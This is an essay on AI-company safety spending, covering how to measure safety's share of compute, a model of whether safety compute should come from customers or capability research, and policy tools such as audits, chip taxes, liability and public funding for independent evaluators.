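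Neither 20% nor a third comes from a calculation of costs and benefits. The right share depends on how dangerous a company's systems are and how much more safety research would achieve, so a third could be too little for a company close to superintelligence and a waste for one that makes translation software. A fixed share still has practical advantages, because spending grows automatically with the company, and each company loses less by complying when its rivals are bound by the same rule. In the example above, a rule requiring both companies to put at least 30 units into safety would raise the earnings of both.

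Safety's share of the budget also leaves out the revenue a company loses when it delays a model for safety. Anthropic earned about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a month's delay cost it a tenth of one month's revenue, it would lose $270 million, more than a third of its estimated yearly spending on safety computing.

### Why data-centre spending is a poor denominator

People sometimes compare safety spending with what companies spend on data centres, which is so much that almost any safety budget looks tiny beside it. The table shows the $0.7 billion estimate for Anthropic divided by four different amounts.

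| Compared with | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training, research and internal use | $11.9 billion a year | 6% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $17.9 billion a year | 4% |
| Revenue | $32.6 billion a year | 2.2% |
| Long-term commitments, mostly for computing power | $900.9 billion in total | 0.08% |

The last figure comes from Mint, which reports that only about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. Dividing one year's safety spending by many years of commitments makes safety's share look far too small. Capital spending has the same problem. If a company uses a $10 billion data centre for five years, the data centre costs about $2 billion a year, so dividing one year's safety spending by the full $10 billion understates the share fivefold.

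Much of the money also pays for computing power that the leading AI developers don't use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Often one company pays for a data centre and another trains models in it. A developer that rents all its chips could have almost no capital spending, so by this measure it would look highly committed to safety even if it spent little on it.

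Capital spending shows that the industry could afford to spend more on safety. But computing power for research is a better denominator for judging how a company divides its effort, because safety and capability research compete for it directly.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

An AI company can give safety research a larger share of its computing power only by taking it from other uses. Gan's model of a single AI company starts with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating a company's coding to outperforming top human experts, while the company's computing power doubles every six months. The danger it considers is a permanent loss of human control.

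Part of that danger builds up every month that a risky system exists, and part comes from each step to a more capable one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the learning happens without any computing power set aside for it, for instance by observing models in use, and the other half has diminishing returns:

- speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

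Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 37%.

If the computing power for safety research comes from customers, they get less service now but capability advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows and safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. At the allocation Gan examines, moving one percentage point of computing power from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. It also reduces the danger 25% more than taking that point from customers would.

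This delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends. If customers would then receive more than 63.5% of all computing power, the delay hurts them so much that it is better to take the computing power for safety from them now. Below 63.5%, capability research should also give some up. In Gan's main case, customers receive 95% after the period ends, so the computing power for safety should come from them. In the alternative case, they can use only 45%, so capability research should contribute.

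The threshold varies a good deal. A larger safety programme strengthens the case for taking more computing power from capability research, because each further cut to customers' share hurts them more as that share shrinks. The case is also stronger when a company already puts most of its computing power into capability research, because each percentage point it gives up then slows progress less. Gan finds that when capability research gets more than 64% of the computing power, the safety programme's share should come from capability research, however much computing power customers could use.

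Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that more safety work there should come out of the capability research budget. The evidence for this is thin. After subtracting its estimate for free users, Tom's Hardware gets 66% for training, research and internal use. Safety research, at 6% of that share, takes up about four points, which would leave at most 62% for capability research, just below Gan's cut-off. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate for free users is an upper limit, but any internal use that isn't research would lower it. A more accurate breakdown of Anthropic's costs could therefore change the conclusion.

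Gan's argument about timing is stronger. Knowledge reduces only the danger that comes after it, so it helps more when gained early. Using computing power for safety early also takes less from customers, because models are weaker and the company has less computing power for them to lose. Under each of the three plans in the table, customers lose about 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth.

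| Plan, all paid for by customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change, 5% for safety | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for safety until 30% of the capability gains have happened, then 5% | 52% |
| Safety share adjusted at twelve stages, highest at the start | 51% |

These percentages are assumptions, not estimates. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25%, the last plan lowers it to 14%. In both scenarios, the plan removes about half of the danger that accumulates over the period, so the second result is not independent evidence for the first.

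Gan also assumed that safety research works fairly well, choosing a value at which a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. When he instead assumed that safety research is weak, carries over poorly to stronger models and speeds up capability, a safety share of about 14.5% throughout lowered the risk only from 98.6% to 98.1%. The case for spending early is still reasonable, but it weakens if safety research becomes much more productive once researchers can study stronger models.

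### How to make companies pay

A government that wants companies to pay more must also be able to check whether they do. This is difficult because a safety experiment and a capability experiment can use the same chips, code and staff.

| Method | What someone has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Whether the company did what it promised | The company can drop it |
| Required share | Which work counts as safety | Companies can relabel work |
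| Tax on AI chips | How many chips a company buys | It can reduce safety work too |
| Liability | Who caused the harm | Nobody can sue after extinction |
| Public funding | What the grants paid for | It doesn't slow the race |

Voluntary pledges are the easiest to get. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. But Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety. A pledge that an auditor could check would state the share of computing power set aside for safety, the total it applies to, the period and the definition of safety work. Companies would also have to keep accounts that show this share, but Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload.

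Anthropic's proposals for measuring AI development would help, including one to track how much computing power goes to AI research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could reproduce another measure, the share of research led by AI, and have a third party validate it. Validating the safety share would be at least as useful, because companies have a reason to overstate it.

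Requiring minimum shares would stop a careless company from undercutting the others. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares for customers and for "transparent" safety research. Cloud providers could do some of the checking because they can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that doesn't show whether an experiment is about safety.

Auditors could check a company's reported safety spending by sampling its computing jobs. Suppose a company says that 30% of its research computing goes to safety. Auditors choose 400 of the jobs it labelled as safety, giving larger jobs a greater chance of selection, and agree with the label on 240, or 60%. The company's real share is then about 18%, with a margin of error of less than two points. Disagreement between auditors about what counts as safety would probably matter more than the sampling error. Requiring companies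 to publish the results of their safety research would also discourage them from labelling valuable capability research as safety, since they would have to share it with their rivals. But some safety results are dangerous to publish, and a company could still meet its quota with worthless experiments.

A tax on AI chips is much easier to check, because the authorities only have to count chips. Charles Jones has raised the idea of using one to fund safety research. A 1% charge on Anthropic's computing costs would raise about $180 million a year, close to the high estimate of what governments worldwide now spend on AI safety. The government would still have to distinguish safety work from capability work when it spent the money, but grant applicants wouldn't be trying to reduce a tax bill.

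The tax also makes safety experiments more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, if identical companies scale all their computing power by a factor c, their safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all computing power improves safety by 19% if θ is 0.5 and reduces it by 16% if θ is 1.5. A tax that makes companies buy fewer chips therefore reduces safety when θ is 0.5 and improves it when θ is 1.5, before counting any research that the revenue pays for. A refund for safety work would avoid the harm, but it would again give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. Since the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, much of a general chip tax would also fall on companies that pose little danger.

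Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by The Anh Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can hold back too much innovation.

Liability means making a company pay for the harm it causes. Courts wouldn't need to decide which experiments counted as safety research, and companies would gain nothing by relabelling other work as safety research. In the example with two companies, cutting safety earns a company $5.7 billion and raises the risk of an accident by one percentage point. Cutting safety stops being worthwhile if the company expects to pay more than about $570 billion for an accident it causes. On paper, Anthropic's shares are worth enough to cover that, but a start-up worth $10 billion has far less to lose and could take the risk. A government could require companies to carry insurance for at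 least part of the damage.

It could be hard to prove that a particular model caused a cyberattack or helped someone make a weapon, so companies would expect to avoid paying for some of the harm. Liability also adds no deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It works best for serious accidents that leave the courts functioning and the company able to pay damages.

Public funding suits research that everyone can use and no company wants to pay for. An independent laboratory with no model to sell has less reason than an AI company to disguise capability work as safety research, and a government can require it to publish its results. But a company might respond to public research by cutting its own, and publicly funded researchers would still need access to the company's models.

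No single method is enough, but some work well together. Standard accounts of research computing should come first, because without them nobody can check a pledge or enforce a required share for safety. Governments could then combine a modest charge on computing power, to fund independent work, with liability for ordinary accidents. A required share is harder to justify until auditors can agree reasonably well on what counts as safety work. If they can't, a government could require specific tests before release and let the company decide how much to spend on passing them.

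### Outside scrutiny and AI wealth

Several of these methods depend on outsiders who can examine AI companies freely and impartially. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is starting to depend on the value of AI companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, has a large grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

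Funding that depends on AI share prices could become unstable. If a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and spends a tenth of its assets each year, it can give $1 billion. After a 70% fall in the share price, it can give $300 million. Open Philanthropy's funding pause in 2022, after a fall in Meta's share price, shows that such falls can disrupt giving. This might not matter much if the price fell because AI progress had stalled. But if it fell because of a serious accident, the field would lose most of its money when it needed it most. Foundations can best protect against this by selling shares early and making grants that last several years.

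Donors with AI shares may also avoid groups whose work would lower the shares' price, such as campaigns for strict limits on development. Giving shares away doesn't remove this conflict for Anthropic's founders. Mint reports that they can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep their votes in a special share that controls 50.1% of votes on most matters. A charity they fund could therefore be examining a company that its donors still run.

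The reply is that work critical of AI companies is getting done. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR analysed internal data Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. Refusing all money connected with AI would also leave the field with much less, since governments provide far less than donors do.

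Depending on AI companies for access may be a more serious problem than depending on them for money. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free in its research. Anthropic also removed details from METR's report, so METR could not give more precise estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

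That is a reasonable argument for keeping some details from the public, but not from a government auditor who is bound to secrecy. With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer need an invitation, and a charge on computing power could pay for their work without a donor. They would then depend on politicians, who can cancel a programme abruptly, as Congress did with NASA's search for aliens. Evaluators funded partly by the public and partly by unrelated donors would be harder for either side to silence.
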